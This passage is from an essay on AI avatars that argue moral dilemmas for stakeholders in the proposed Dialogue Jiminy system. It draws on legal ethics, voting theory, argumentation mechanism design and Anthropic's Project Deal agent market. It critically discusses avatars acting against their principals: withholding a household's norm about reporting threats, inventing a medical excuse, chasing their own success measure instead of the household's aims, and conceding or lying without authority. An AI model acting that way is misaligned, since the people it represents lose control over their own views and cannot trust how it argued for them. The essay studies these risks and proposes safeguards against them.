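| Neither | Collect data without permission | Comply with the law and the GDPR |

In a system that always goes on to level four, the household's privacy norm makes no difference to the advice, because it loses whenever the avatar uses it. But if the system can stop early, dropping the norm because it always loses would be a bad mistake. Nothing else at level two opposes the manufacturer's argument for collecting data, so without the norm the system finds no dilemma and stops there. If the avatar uses the norm, the dispute continues to level four, where the law defeats data collection.

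These results assume that a dialogue would weigh the arguments as the Autonomous Jiminy does, and that no other avatar may cite the household's norm on its behalf. They also do not determine what the speaker does next. Liao and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the advisor blocks every action it has not recommended, and another in which it only advises a device that can reason about morality for itself. The speaker would stay silent in the first case but might still report the threat in the second. If a statute requires such reports, a speaker that complies with the law would report the threat anyway.

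Did the avatar serve the household? In its favour, it left out only an argument that loses to privacy on the household's own norms.

Yet the argument for privacy loses at level four whatever the avatar does. Privacy was the household's only reason against reporting, and its remaining norm favours warning the authorities about an event that could kill many people. One family might well prefer that nobody listened in, but still want the speaker to warn someone if its privacy argument is going to lose anyway. Another might care about privacy because it doesn't want the police to hear its conversations, and the avatar's silence would give it most of what it wanted.

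Both families rank privacy above reporting, but the ranking doesn't specify what an avatar should do when privacy is about to be overruled. An avatar that decides this itself has made a choice about its family's values.

### Why give an avatar discretion

The simplest reason to let an avatar choose its own strategy is that nobody can plan a whole argument in advance. If the other side had only three possible replies each time, it could play its first five turns in 243 ways, and more than one avatar may be arguing against the household. A family can write general instructions, such as never to give up on privacy, but something still has to interpret them after an unexpected reply.

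An avatar without discretion would also put its stakeholder at a disadvantage if other avatars could choose which norms to state. It would have to state every norm, and the others could use those norms against it, as happened with the manufacturer's norm about business in Norway.

Withholding information is also often innocent. Wu and colleagues imagine two avatars arranging a meeting, one looking for the earliest slot and the other protecting its user's preparation time. The avatars can exchange acceptable times without explaining them, and most people would want the same discretion from anyone who spoke for them. Wu and colleagues ask how such agents can reach agreement without revealing more of either user's preferences than the negotiation requires.

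However, this argument depends on what the other avatars may do. If the rules ensured that honesty put no one at a disadvantage, as designers of strategy-proof procedures try to do, an avatar would have less need to withhold anything.

People also hand over such choices willingly. Nobody thinks a woman loses her autonomy by letting her lawyer decide which witness to question first. *One Person, One Bot* takes this view of political agents, but in its proposal the citizen decides how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in. In the DJ4ME project, by contrast, the designers promise avatars "full control", in the University of Luxembourg's words. The comparison with a lawyer supports discretion that a stakeholder has granted, and the amount may differ between stakeholders.

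### What discretion can do to the principal's aims

Tactics can be right or wrong in themselves. In the smart home that detected marijuana, the family's shared norms include the teenager's rule that smoking for a medical purpose is not illegal behaviour. Suppose the family's avatar keeps the police away by suggesting that the smoking was medical. The parents wanted the police kept out of it, but they may still be appalled by how the avatar did it. They have no reason to think their son is ill, and they would rather have faced the police than have the avatar make that kind of excuse for them.

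Such a tactic harms the parents even if nobody finds out, because it makes them party to something they reject. It can also harm others. An avatar that keeps asking why until its opponents run out of reasons may defeat a norm that its own stakeholder thinks is sound.

A subtler danger is that the avatar pursues its measure of success instead of what the stakeholder cares about. Designers have to give an avatar some such measure if it is to choose among moves. If an avatar scores well when its claims are unrefuted at the end, it will do best by claiming only what nobody disputes. In the smart-speaker example, "prevent the report" is far easier to achieve than "protect privacy", and the avatar can do the first without the second by keeping quiet about the reporting norm. A household that checked only whether the police had come might never notice that the goal had changed.

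### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated the same problem with members of parliament. A delegate votes as constituents have instructed, while a trustee follows his or her own judgment, even against their wishes. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774, arguing in part that it makes little sense to decide before the debate.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin argued that each side is partly right. A representative who only carries out instructions is a mere instrument, and one who ignores what people want is looking after them rather than representing them. She held that a representative should act independently in people's interests while staying responsive to their wishes, and owes them a good explanation if their interests and wishes conflict.

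Neither a pure delegate nor a trustee seems to be the right model for the smart speaker. A pure delegate for the household would state both norms whenever the facts triggered them, ignoring how the household ranks them. A trustee might drop the reporting norm because it believes families who call the police come to regret it, even though this family never expressed that view of its interests.

Burke's point about debate is a serious objection to treating the avatar as a delegate. If no avatar may change its position, avatars have nothing to discuss, and a persuasion dialogue just lists their norms slowly. But an avatar can concede some points without changing what its stakeholder believes. For example, the law's avatar can accept that a company is not registered in Norway after all. It would be very different for the household's avatar to accept, on the household's behalf, that privacy matters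 less than the household thought.

Other reasons for having trustees apply poorly to avatars. A member of parliament needs discretion partly because thousands of constituents want different things, whereas an avatar usually has one principal. The family that shares an avatar is an exception, since the avatar would have to choose between the parents and the teenager. Voters can also remove a trustee at the next election. An avatar with full control would have the same freedom as a trustee, but the plans for DJ4ME include no equivalent of an election.

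The delegate is the better model for the avatar that represents the law. If this avatar could choose not to mention the GDPR, it would have discretion similar to a prosecutor's, but no office would be accountable for how it used that discretion.

### What clients leave to their lawyers

American legal ethics divides the decisions more precisely. Rule 1.2(a), which appears in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires lawyers to abide by a client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and to consult the client about the means. Lawyers may also take action that the client has impliedly authorised. The client has the final say on whether to settle a case and, in a criminal case, on how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial, and whether to testify. According to the State Bar of Michigan, lawyers decide which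 motions to file and which witnesses to call, though they should keep clients informed and consider their preferences.

According to the comments on the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015), clients usually defer to lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on how much to spend and on concern for third persons whom the case might harm. The rule does not specify who prevails when they disagree about means. They should look for a solution both can accept, and if they fail, the lawyer may withdraw or the client may dismiss the lawyer.

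Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions have tested the division. David Barnes, whom a New York jury had convicted of robbery and assault, sent his court-appointed appeal lawyer a list of points to raise. The lawyer rejected most of them, invited comments on seven points he was considering, and argued three of the seven. He also submitted a brief that Barnes had written himself. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the Court held that Barnes had no constitutional right to make his appointed lawyer argue every reasonable point he wanted. Chief Justice Burger relied on experienced advocates' advice that weak arguments undermine strong ones, and quoted an earlier justice, Robert Jackson: "Legal contentions, like the currency, depreciate through over-issue."

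Justice Blackmun agreed with the result, but thought that ethically a lawyer should give his best advice and then argue whichever reasonable points the client insists on. Justice Brennan dissented. He wrote that a defendant may want to maintain his innocence even if another approach is more likely to reduce his punishment, may insist on an argument for political reasons, or may want to protect somebody else. Brennan also pointed out that lawyers have their own interests, such as finishing quickly when the fee is fixed or keeping the good opinion of judges. A lawyer's judgment about which tactic is most effective therefore depends on what he thinks the client wants to achieve, and possibly on what suits the lawyer.

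Brennan accepted that lawyers need authority during a trial, where they may have minutes or seconds to decide, but he thought an appeal leaves time for the client to choose. An avatar's dialogue may be over in less than a second, but the household wrote its norms long before and had time to think about how to use them. By Brennan's reasoning, the avatar should have authority over moves that nobody could have planned, but the household should decide whether to use a norm it wrote, unless it has left that decision to the avatar.

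In the second case, Louisiana charged Robert McCoy with murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. McCoy insisted that he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed them. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence against McCoy was overwhelming. Over McCoy's objections, English conceded to the jury that McCoy was the killer but argued that he had lacked the intent required for first-degree murder, hoping to save him from execution. The jury returned three death verdicts.

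In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that maintaining innocence is an objective of the defense, which a lawyer may not override by conceding guilt. McCoy's lawyer, English, aimed to avoid a death sentence, but that may not have been McCoy's aim. A defendant might want above all not to admit to killing members of his family, or prefer a small chance of going free to a life in prison.

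McCoy did not have to prove that the concession had affected the verdict, because he was wronged as soon as the trial court let English make a decision that belonged to McCoy. This is hard to reconcile with Jarrett and colleagues' proposal that a language agent does its job as a representative if the expected value of the outcome stays the same. Suppose the household's avatar conceded that privacy does not matter here, but the speaker would have reported the threat even without the concession. The avatar has done no harm by the outcome test, but the reasoning in *McCoy* suggests that it has wronged the household.

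The court distinguished an earlier case, *Florida v. Nixon*, in which the defendant neither approved nor opposed his lawyer's plan to concede guilt and complained only after the trial, so the lawyer had not overridden him. Most people whom avatars represent will probably be more like Nixon than McCoy, judging by how few Habermolt users ever revised what their agents said for them. But Nixon's lawyer had raised the plan with him, and a household's silence about strategy can likewise matter only if someone has asked the household about it.

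The lawyers' rule supports two conclusions about the withheld norm. Choosing which arguments to pursue is one of SCOTUSblog's examples of the "trial management" that *McCoy* leaves to lawyers, so the avatar could withhold the reporting norm. But the omission may leave the authorities without warning of an event that could kill many people, and lawyers normally defer to their clients on concern for third persons, so the decision would belong to the person the avatar represents. The second conclusion seems better. It depends on how the omission would affect other people, so the avatar could still choose between arguments that would have much the same effect.

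### Where the comparison with lawyers fails

Lawyers may choose how to pursue a client's goals because they are supposed to be good at it. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that language models are skilled enough to be given the same freedom. They ran 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, under formal rules much like those planned for the Dialogue Jiminy. The debaters were 13 students and nine programs (three language models in three configurations each). A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting their own.

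Crowdworkers who compared excerpts ranked all nine programs above every student for persuasiveness. When Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters by who had won, a student came first and students took half of the top ten places. One program, which picked out its most persuasive sentences and drew on a database of arguments, ranked first for seeming persuasive but thirteenth for winning. The debates covered a single topic, and the models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) are well behind the best of late 2026, so newer avatars may well argue better.

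Each program also judged for itself whether it had lost, and better models would not remove this difficulty. Robinson and colleagues warn that some models may concede too easily and others too rarely. If the household's avatar gives up early because of how a company trained its language model, the concession is based on neither the household's wishes nor expert judgment.

An avatar also differs from a lawyer in that it supplies evidence as well as arguments. Courts get their evidence from witnesses, so a lawyer can leave out a weak argument without changing the evidence. But the system's only evidence of what the household believes is its avatar's norms, so if the avatar leaves out the reporting norm, the system no longer has any sign that the household thinks devices should report grave threats. Stakeholders were included so that their moral views would count, and the more their avatars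 edit those views, the less the advice is based on them.

Everyone in court knows that a lawyer may argue a point the client does not believe, but in the Dialogue Jiminy, an avatar's arguments are recorded as its stakeholder's moral view.

The safeguards also differ. A lawyer has a conscience and a licence to lose, may refuse a tactic that the client demands, and can telephone the client during an adjournment. The division between ends and means depends on the duty to consult the person represented. The avatar exists because the household is out of reach, so the consultation has to happen before the dialogue starts.

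### Discretion within limits

Under the comments of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a client who will be out of reach may authorise a lawyer's specific actions in advance. The lawyer may rely on this unless circumstances change materially, and the client may revoke it at any time. An avatar's designers could get similar authorisation by showing the household the four options in the smart-speaker example, with the advice that follows from each, and asking which it wants. They should also ask what it wants if the decision is going to go against privacy. This takes a few minutes and settles the question on which the two families differed.

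Advance approval can become unreliable when circumstances change. A household may agree to withhold the reporting norm with a neighbour's tax fraud in mind, and then the speaker overhears a plan for a massacre. A lawyer would see at once that the permission no longer holds, but an avatar might not, so it needs a safe default. The obvious default is to act as a delegate outside the approved cases and state every norm the facts trigger. That way, the avatar at least puts forward nothing the household has not said.

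Some tactics should be off limits whatever the household prefers. Lying is the clearest case, and it is unusually easy to prevent in rule-based avatars because a program can compare each claim with the stakeholder's stored norms and the agreed facts, and block any that these don't support. Free text from a language model is harder to check, and experiments on delegated dishonesty suggest that the temptation to lie is real. Massachusetts lawyers should likewise reject a client's request for abusive tactics, a limit that protects other people and that the client cannot waive. Client and lawyer may also agree to exclude particular means that either of them dislikes. The parents in the smart home could similarly forbid excuses about their son's health.

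A ban on lying would not by itself stop the household's avatar from withholding a norm. Whether it can stay silent depends on the rules of the dialogue. Pardo and colleagues list five speech acts, none of which lets an avatar ask another whether its stakeholder holds a given view. The rules that Robinson and colleagues used do include a question, and the listed replies are to claim the point, claim its opposite, or retract it. If the law's avatar asked whether devices should report grave threats, the household's avatar could answer truthfully and lose its advantage. Either of the other replies would misstate what the household believes. If designers added a refusal to answer, the avatar could keep a confidence without lying, though the other avatars could draw conclusions from the refusal, as people do.

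An avatar could consult its principal before making an important concession. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a financial avatar pauses a purchase that would push the user's portfolio past a chosen limit and asks for a decision, even though it was originally told to buy. The two avatars arranging a meeting go back to their users if no time suits both.

Such questions take up the user's attention, and Wu and colleagues propose a score that counts this as a cost:

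AOI = U − λP

AOI stands for Agentic Oversight Index. U is the value the avatar delivers after its running costs, P is the burden of supervising it, and λ sets how heavily that burden counts. By this measure, asking the user is worthwhile only if the improvement in the result outweighs the burden of the interruption. This is sensible for routine errands, but in a moral decision, being asked is part of what the household wants. The formula reflects this only if U includes the value people place on deciding for themselves.

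An avatar often cannot consult the people it represents, as in the self-driving car and the smart home. In these cases, it would help if avatars could lose an argument without conceding it. If the law outranks the household, the dialogue can end with the law's argument prevailing and the household's objection still on record. The avatar then needs no authority to change the household's position, and nobody has to pretend that the household changed its mind. Barnes's lawyer did something similar when he gave the judges his client's own brief along with his.

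Finally, the avatar could disclose its strategy afterwards. A useful account would list the norms the avatar withheld, the concessions it made, and what would have happened otherwise. The Autonomous Jiminy could work out what would have happened by running the case again with the withheld norm restored. The household might then learn that the speaker did not report a threat only because the household's avatar had withheld a norm the household wrote.

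Disclosure comes too late to change that decision, and people may not read it. It is also unclear who else should see it. If the other stakeholders read it, they will know about the norm next time and the tactic will work only once, which may be a good reason to tell them. If a household would be embarrassed for the others to learn how its avatar won, it has some reason to doubt that it wanted to win that way.

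### What the Dialogue Jiminy's claim needs

The freedom Pardo and colleagues would give avatars makes them more useful to their stakeholders. But it also lets an avatar decide what the household would want once privacy had been overridden, and nothing in the proposal prevents this.

The claim that an avatar's freedom to choose its own strategy preserves autonomy could hold if the household set the aims, including which norm gives way and what to fall back on, and knowingly left the remaining choices to the avatar. The household would also need a way to rule out means it finds shameful, and an assurance that no avatar acting in its name will abandon one of the household's convictions. The household would then exercise its autonomy by giving these instructions, and the avatar's freedom would be one way of carrying them out.

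The existing plans could accommodate much of this, since the University of Luxembourg's language interface would accept instructions on strategy. If the avatars had to obey those instructions, they would have "full control" only over what the household had left open. Some households would leave nearly everything open, but a household should be able to decide everything itself, even if its avatar then lost more arguments.

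## Can the rules keep strategic avatars fair to everyone?

A household can approve its avatar's tactics only for itself. The other stakeholders have not agreed to those tactics, which work by changing what those stakeholders get. For example, of the three neighbours who share an entrance camera, Ben wants to delete recordings quickly and Carla wants to keep them for a month. Suppose somebody stole a parcel of Ben's last week, and his avatar argues for privacy without mentioning the theft. If Carla's avatar gives way because the building seems safe, she loses something she cares about through that omission. Her instructions may have been perfect, but she would have seen the matter differently had she known about the theft.

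How much avatars gain from such tactics depends partly on the procedure's rules, which designers can change. A procedure is *strategy-proof* if no participant can gain by misreporting their views, whatever the others report. The best-known results about this property concern voting.

### A vote that rewards a misreport

Suppose the camera has filmed a stranger forcing open a letterbox. The neighbours' avatars each vote to delete the recording, keep it, or send it to the police. The option with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the recording goes to the police.

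| Neighbour | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Delete | Keep | Police |
| Ana | Keep | Delete | Police |
| Carla | Police | Keep | Delete |

If all three avatars vote honestly, each option gets one vote and the recording goes to the police, which is the result Ben likes least. If Ben's avatar instead votes to keep the recording, that option wins two votes to one. Conitzer and Walsh introduce this problem with an election that has the same structure in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*.

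Ben's misreport may even have improved the decision, since two of the three neighbours prefer keeping the recording to sending it to the police, and two prefer keeping it to deleting it. Conitzer and Walsh grant that strategic voting can look harmless, but they describe several problems with it. The votes no longer show what people want, so anyone who later reviews the camera policy will think Ben likes to keep recordings. An option that most people like can lose because each of them expects the others not to support it. Voters who know less about the others also vote less effectively, so Carla's influence would depend on how well her avatar guesses the others' votes, which has nothing to do with her views about the camera.

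In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem altogether. Their theorem covers every rule that always picks exactly one winner from three or more options, does not use chance, and lets voters rank the options in any order. Under any such rule, either one fixed voter always gets their first choice, some option can never win, or in some situations a voter gains by misreporting their ranking. The theorem does not show how often those situations arise.

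Relaxing one of its conditions can make honesty safe, but doing so has a drawback. With only two options, for example, nobody gains by misreporting in a majority vote, but whoever chooses the options can determine the result. If the neighbours' system offers only "delete" and "police", deletion wins, and if it offers only "keep" and "police", keeping wins.

Limiting the rankings people may have works better for some questions, such as how long to keep recordings. The neighbours settled that by taking the middle of 3, 7 and 30 days. Carla wants 30. Her avatar gains nothing by asking for more, and asking for fewer than 7 would only move the result further from 30. This rule is strategy-proof if everyone has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction. But suppose Carla thinks 7 days is too short to help after a burglary during a holiday,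 yet long enough for neighbours to spy on one another. She would still like 30 days best but would rather have 3 than 7, and her avatar could get her 3 by pretending that it was her favourite.

A lottery can also be strategy-proof, though few people would want one to decide whether a camera calls the police. Each avatar could submit an honest vote, and the system would draw one at random as the decision. With three or more options, this is the only strategy-proof method that never picks an option everyone likes less than some other option.

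Some researchers have hoped to make misreporting too hard to work out. Under the single transferable vote, for instance, finding a misreport that gets a voter a better result is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case as the number of options grows. This doesn't protect the neighbours, because an avatar can try all six ways to rank their three options.

### Letting the procedure do the strategising

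The *revelation principle* is more encouraging. Roughly, if strategic participants settle into a stable pattern of play under some procedure, another procedure can produce the same outcomes from direct reports of their views, with no incentive to misreport. The new procedure works out each participant's best strategy and plays it for them. Ben's avatar would submit his true ranking, and the system itself would count his vote for keeping the recording.

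As Conitzer and Walsh point out, the general version of the principle guarantees less than strategy-proofness. Honesty is best on average, given what each participant expects of the others, but a participant may still do better by misreporting in a particular case. The principle gives full strategy-proofness only if everyone in the original procedure already had a strategy that was best whatever the others did. It also assumes that participants can work out their best strategies. When they cannot, a procedure that does not reward honesty sometimes works better than any that does.

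This is a problem for the Dialogue Jiminy. If the principle holds for it, a central system could reach the same recommendations from honest statements, without avatars choosing strategies. Unlike the Autonomous Jiminy, this system would work out the best strategy for each stakeholder in turn, and it would do so equally well for everyone, including people who could not have afforded a clever avatar.

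But the principle reproduces outcomes whether or not they are fair. If the manufacturer would have got its way through strategic play, it also gets its way in the honest version. Stakeholders would also have to tell the system more than their norms, such as what they would settle for if they lost. If the manufacturer runs the system, the household would be revealing its fallback position to the other side.

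Voters in these theorems have fixed rankings, but a good moral argument can change what someone wants, and a person who changes their mind for a good reason has not been cheated. However, replacing ballots with arguments does not by itself solve the problem. Gibbard proved a broader theorem that covers any procedure in which participants with unrestricted preferences choose actions and fixed rules turn those actions into a result. Unless one participant dictates the result or only two results are possible, somebody's best action sometimes depends on what the others do.

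A system can reject an argument if the avatar has no norm or fact to support it, whereas a voter can submit any ranking in a secret ballot and no one can prove it false. These theorems assume that no such check exists. A system may also stop with several acceptable extensions and leave the dilemma open. Some voting rules that return several winners are strategy-proof, under certain assumptions about how voters compare sets of winners. But Conitzer and Walsh warn that strategic voting becomes a problem again once anyone adds a way to choose one winner from the set, as the Jiminy's ranking of stakeholders is meant to do.

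### When it pays to show every argument

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, were the first to study these incentives in systems of arguments that defeat one another. In their model, all participants reveal arguments at the same time, and the system accepts the grounded extension. They assume an outside checker catches anyone who invents an argument, as a court punishes perjury. Participants can still hide arguments, which Rahwan and Larson consider almost impossible to detect.

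An example shows why someone would do so. Four arguments about a smart speaker might run as follows:

1. The household's avatar says that the speaker's transcripts count as accurate. The family wrote this norm with shopping lists in mind.
2. The manufacturer's avatar says that the speaker often mishears, so a transcript proves nothing.
3. The law's avatar says that a transcript shows a threat, so the speaker should report it.
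4. The household's avatar says that conversations at home are private, so the speaker should not report them.

The first argument, the family's remark about shopping lists, defeats the second, the second defeats the third, and the third defeats the fourth. If the system considers all four, it accepts the first and third, and the speaker reports the conversation. If the household's avatar hides the first argument, which had been helping the other side, the system accepts the second and fourth, and the conversation stays private.

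In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé apply this pattern of defeats to participants who each care about one *focal argument* and treat the rest as means to it. They prove that a participant never gains by hiding arguments if none of its own arguments defeats the focal one, directly or through a chain with an odd number of defeats. In the example, the chain from the first argument to the fourth has three defeats. If participants can also invent arguments, a participant still gains nothing by lying if, in addition, no argument it lacks would help to defend the focal one. This further condition is much harder to satisfy, since an avatar would have an obvious reason to say that the voice came from the television if it could do so without being caught.

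In the 2008 model, participants instead want the system to accept as many of their arguments as possible. Showing everything is then best for a participant if none of their arguments defeats another, directly or through such a chain. Rahwan and Larson present this condition as both necessary and sufficient, but support the claim with a single pattern of defeats. A variant that Rahwan and colleagues later describe suggests that the condition is too strict. Suppose the household's avatar can also say that nobody in the conversation was serious, which defeats the law's argument. The system then accepts all three of the household's arguments whatever the others reveal, so the avatar has no reason to hide the one about transcripts.

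These results are of limited use for the Jiminy. In its smart-speaker example, the household's argument for privacy defeats the household's own argument for reporting, which violates the 2008 condition. More importantly, both papers assume that participants want the system to accept their own arguments. Neither theorem therefore covers the household's avatar, which gained by withholding the reporting norm so that the system would not accept one of the household's arguments.

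The results suggest checking the stakeholders' norms for such chains before the speaker goes on sale. A program could do this and warn the family that its rule about transcripts may one day lead to the loss of its privacy. The family could then limit the rule to shopping, which would give its avatar one less reason to hide anything.

Game theorists who study argument often assume that participants know all the possible arguments and play perfectly. Other researchers give an agent a model of what its opponent knows or believes, which the agent uses to choose what to assert. In a real product, such models would favour whoever has seen the most disputes. A manufacturer's avatar could learn from thousands of homes how household avatars respond, while each household has only its own experience.

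### How much people tell their representatives

People can also be strategic towards their own avatars. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people, Alice and Bob, whose AI representatives choose a weekend activity for them. A number θ describes what each person wants, for instance how sociable the activity should be. Each representative starts from the same default μ, which reflects the general population. If a person reveals a share α of the relevant information, the expected position of the representative is

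E[θ′] = λ(α)θ + (1 − λ(α))μ

where the weight λ rises with α and reaches 1 when the person reveals everything. The joint decision is the average of the two positions. Each person wants to minimise the squared distance between θ and the decision, plus the cost of revealing information, which becomes infinite at full disclosure.

Chen and colleagues find that neither person reveals everything, though the infinite cost of doing so more or less guarantees this. More surprisingly, they find that people reveal more when their wishes lie on opposite sides of the default than when they lie on the same side. The simple functions from their simulations, λ(α) = α with a cost of −ln(1 − α), give the figures below when the default is 0.

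| What Alice and Bob want | Share each reveals | Decision by representatives | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 67% and 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and −3 | 89% and 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 81% and 0% | 1.2 | 2 |

In the first case, two people who want the same thing fail to get it because each leaves part of the explaining to the other. In the third case, Bob tells his representative nothing and gets almost what he wants, because the default is already close to his view and pulls Alice's representative towards it. Alice makes most of the effort and gets a result further from what she wants than if the two had talked directly.

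Taken together, the two people never get a decision closer to their wishes than they would in person. Sending representatives can still be worthwhile if taking part in person takes enough time. In this simple model, Alice and Bob know each other's wishes and can say too little but cannot exaggerate. If they could, averaging would reward it. If Bob asked for 1, Alice would get her 3 by having her representative ask for 5. But the unfairness in the third case arises even if nobody acts strategically, because people with unusual views have to explain themselves at length to get the representation that people with common views get without explaining anything.

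### Several agents, better agents and no agent

Low and Duys concede that people could game Habermolt by sending several agents or by pushing their agent towards an extreme position. They call for game-theoretic research on how easily people can exploit different rules. A rule can prevent one of these tricks but not the other. Using the neighbours' middle number protects against exaggeration, but if Carla sends two extra agents that also ask for 30 days, the five numbers are 3, 7, 30, 30 and 30, and the middle number rises from 7 to 30.

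Argumentation has an advantage here because repeating an argument has no effect. Liao and colleagues did not want a majority to settle what is moral, and the Jiminy does not count how many avatars make the same argument. A second copy defeats the same arguments as the first and is defeated by the same ones. A manufacturer could still gain by registering its insurer and parts supplier as stakeholders if each brought a new argument or a higher place in the ranking.

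Even if everyone were limited to one avatar, the avatars would still differ in quality. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let agents trade their belongings for them (*Project Deal*, 2026). The company's model Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had 100 dollars to spend. The agents then haggled without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals the participants carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

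The researchers ran the market four times. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For items that sold more than once across the four runs, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less. These differences are substantial because half of all items sold for 12 dollars or less. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller 65 dollars for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and 38 dollars when Haiku was.

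The participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Nobody seems to have felt badly cheated, though with so few people Anthropic could have missed a modest preference.

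The participants' instructions also mattered less than the model. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold, on what buyers paid, or, once the researchers controlled for higher asking prices, on what sellers received. If moral argument is similar, the strategy instructions that the Dialogue Jiminy's designers plan to collect may give stakeholders less control than the choice of model does. However, this was a friendly market among colleagues, and the way agents haggle over a bicycle may be a poor guide to how they would argue about the police.

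A seller can discover a bad price by looking up what similar bicycles cost, but a household that loses a moral argument has no such comparison and may conclude that its case was weak. The designers of a smart speaker could guard against this by giving every stakeholder's avatar the same model. If stakeholders bring their own models, the designers could swap them between the two sides, rerun the dispute, and see whether the recommendation changes.

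Some stakeholders have no avatar at all. In the smart-speaker example, the people whom the coming event could kill have the most to lose, but they are not among the three parties the system represents. Liao and colleagues hold that everyone affected should be able to state moral preferences, including people who merely share a space with the device. In the Autonomous Jiminy, the potential victims can at least rely on the household's norm about reporting threats, because the system uses every norm it has. If the household's avatar may withhold that norm, nothing in the system represents the victims' interests. The family's permission does not justify the tactic to the victims, who never agreed to it.

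Designers could add an avatar for people who have none, but nobody would have authorised it and the designers would have to guess those people's views. A simpler safeguard is to forbid avatars from withholding a norm that protects these people. The system stores the norms, so it could check for withheld ones in every case.

### Who ranks the stakeholders?

Even an honest procedure can be unfair if the wrong person wrote the ranking used to settle its dilemmas. Liao and colleagues let the ranking vary with circumstances, because they do not want the law always to come before the manufacturer's image, or the user's wishes always to come before regulators' guidelines. But they do not settle who should write the ranking. In the smart-speaker example, that person has more influence over the recommendation than any avatar could gain by being clever.

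The manufacturer is most likely to set the rules because it builds the device. But it is also a party to the disputes, so letting it write the rules would be like letting one side in a lawsuit appoint the judge. A legislature has a better claim, since it answers to voters and already decides when private wishes must give way. But the law is also a stakeholder, and legislators might put it first in every dispute. The result would be the device that reports every offence, which few people would buy.

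If the stakeholders voted on the ranking, each avatar would have the same reasons to misreport as before, with more at stake. Three stakeholders can be ranked in six ways, so the vote would have six options and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply to it.

It seems better to divide authority according to who bears the consequences. A public body should set the priorities where a decision may seriously harm people outside the home, and the household should set them where it alone is affected. The manufacturer should have to publish the complete ranking of priorities, with worked examples, before anyone buys the device. This division doesn't settle where the household's own affairs end, a question already familiar from self-driving cars.

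### When one person's setting must yield

Suppose each car had a dial, sometimes called an *ethical knob*, that let its owner set how far the car favours its passengers over other people in an unavoidable crash. Millar's argument that the choice belongs to Steve, whose life is at risk, supports such a dial, as does people's disagreement about how much anyone should sacrifice for strangers. An owner who would rather die than kill a child could set the dial accordingly, whereas a fixed rule that protects passengers would override her choice.

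The argument for one compulsory setting is that owners can all end up in more danger if each chooses freely. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, everyone owns a car and spends as much time walking as riding. Ten times a year, one of these cars must kill either its only passenger or two pedestrians. The table gives one resident's yearly risk of dying this way, in chances out of 10,000.

| Resident's own car | All other cars protect their passengers | All other cars minimise deaths |
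|---|---|---|
| Protects its passenger | 20 | 0 |
| Minimises deaths | 30 | 10 |

Each resident is safer with a car that protects its passenger, whatever the others choose. If they all choose such cars, 20 people die every year, but only 10 would die if all the cars minimised deaths. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. A shared rule that cars must minimise deaths would halve each resident's risk, which no resident could do by changing only their own car's setting.

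This argument assumes that the residents are alike. Someone who rides everywhere and rarely walks is safer when all cars protect their passengers, and would be worse off under the shared rule. The case for imposing it on that person has to rest on fairness to pedestrians, who bear the risk and cannot change the cars' settings. The rule could still let an owner who rides alone choose a setting that protects pedestrians more than it requires, because nobody else would bear the added risk.

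An avatar's freedom to withhold norms can follow the same pattern. Each stakeholder may gain by withholding while the others are open, but if every avatar withholds whatever is inconvenient, the advice rests on very few of the views the system was supposed to combine. In that case, the disclosure rules should be the same for every avatar, with no exemptions for individual households. A household could still tell its avatar to give up the household's privacy without arguing for it, if everyone who lives there agreed.

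## What is lost when people do not do the moral thinking themselves?

Suppose the parents in the smart home have given their avatar clear norms and a limited mandate, and it represents them accurately and argues under rules that treat every stakeholder alike. The sensors detect marijuana, the avatars argue, and the house alerts the parents but not the police. The parents later read the record and agree with all of it. Even so, they never had to ask themselves whether their son's smoking was a matter for the police, because the house decided before they knew the question had come up.

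There are reasons to count this as a loss, even though the outcome is right, the avatar stayed within its mandate, and many parents would be relieved.

### Knowing what is right without knowing why

Moral deference means accepting a moral claim because somebody else says it is true. Alison Hills gave the best-known argument against it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In outline, it runs as follows:

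1. An act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. Nobody can act for those reasons without grasping them, which is what Hills calls moral understanding.
3. Someone who accepts a moral verdict on another person's word may come to know that it is true, but does not thereby grasp why.
4. A person who acts on that verdict therefore does the right thing, but the act lacks full moral worth.

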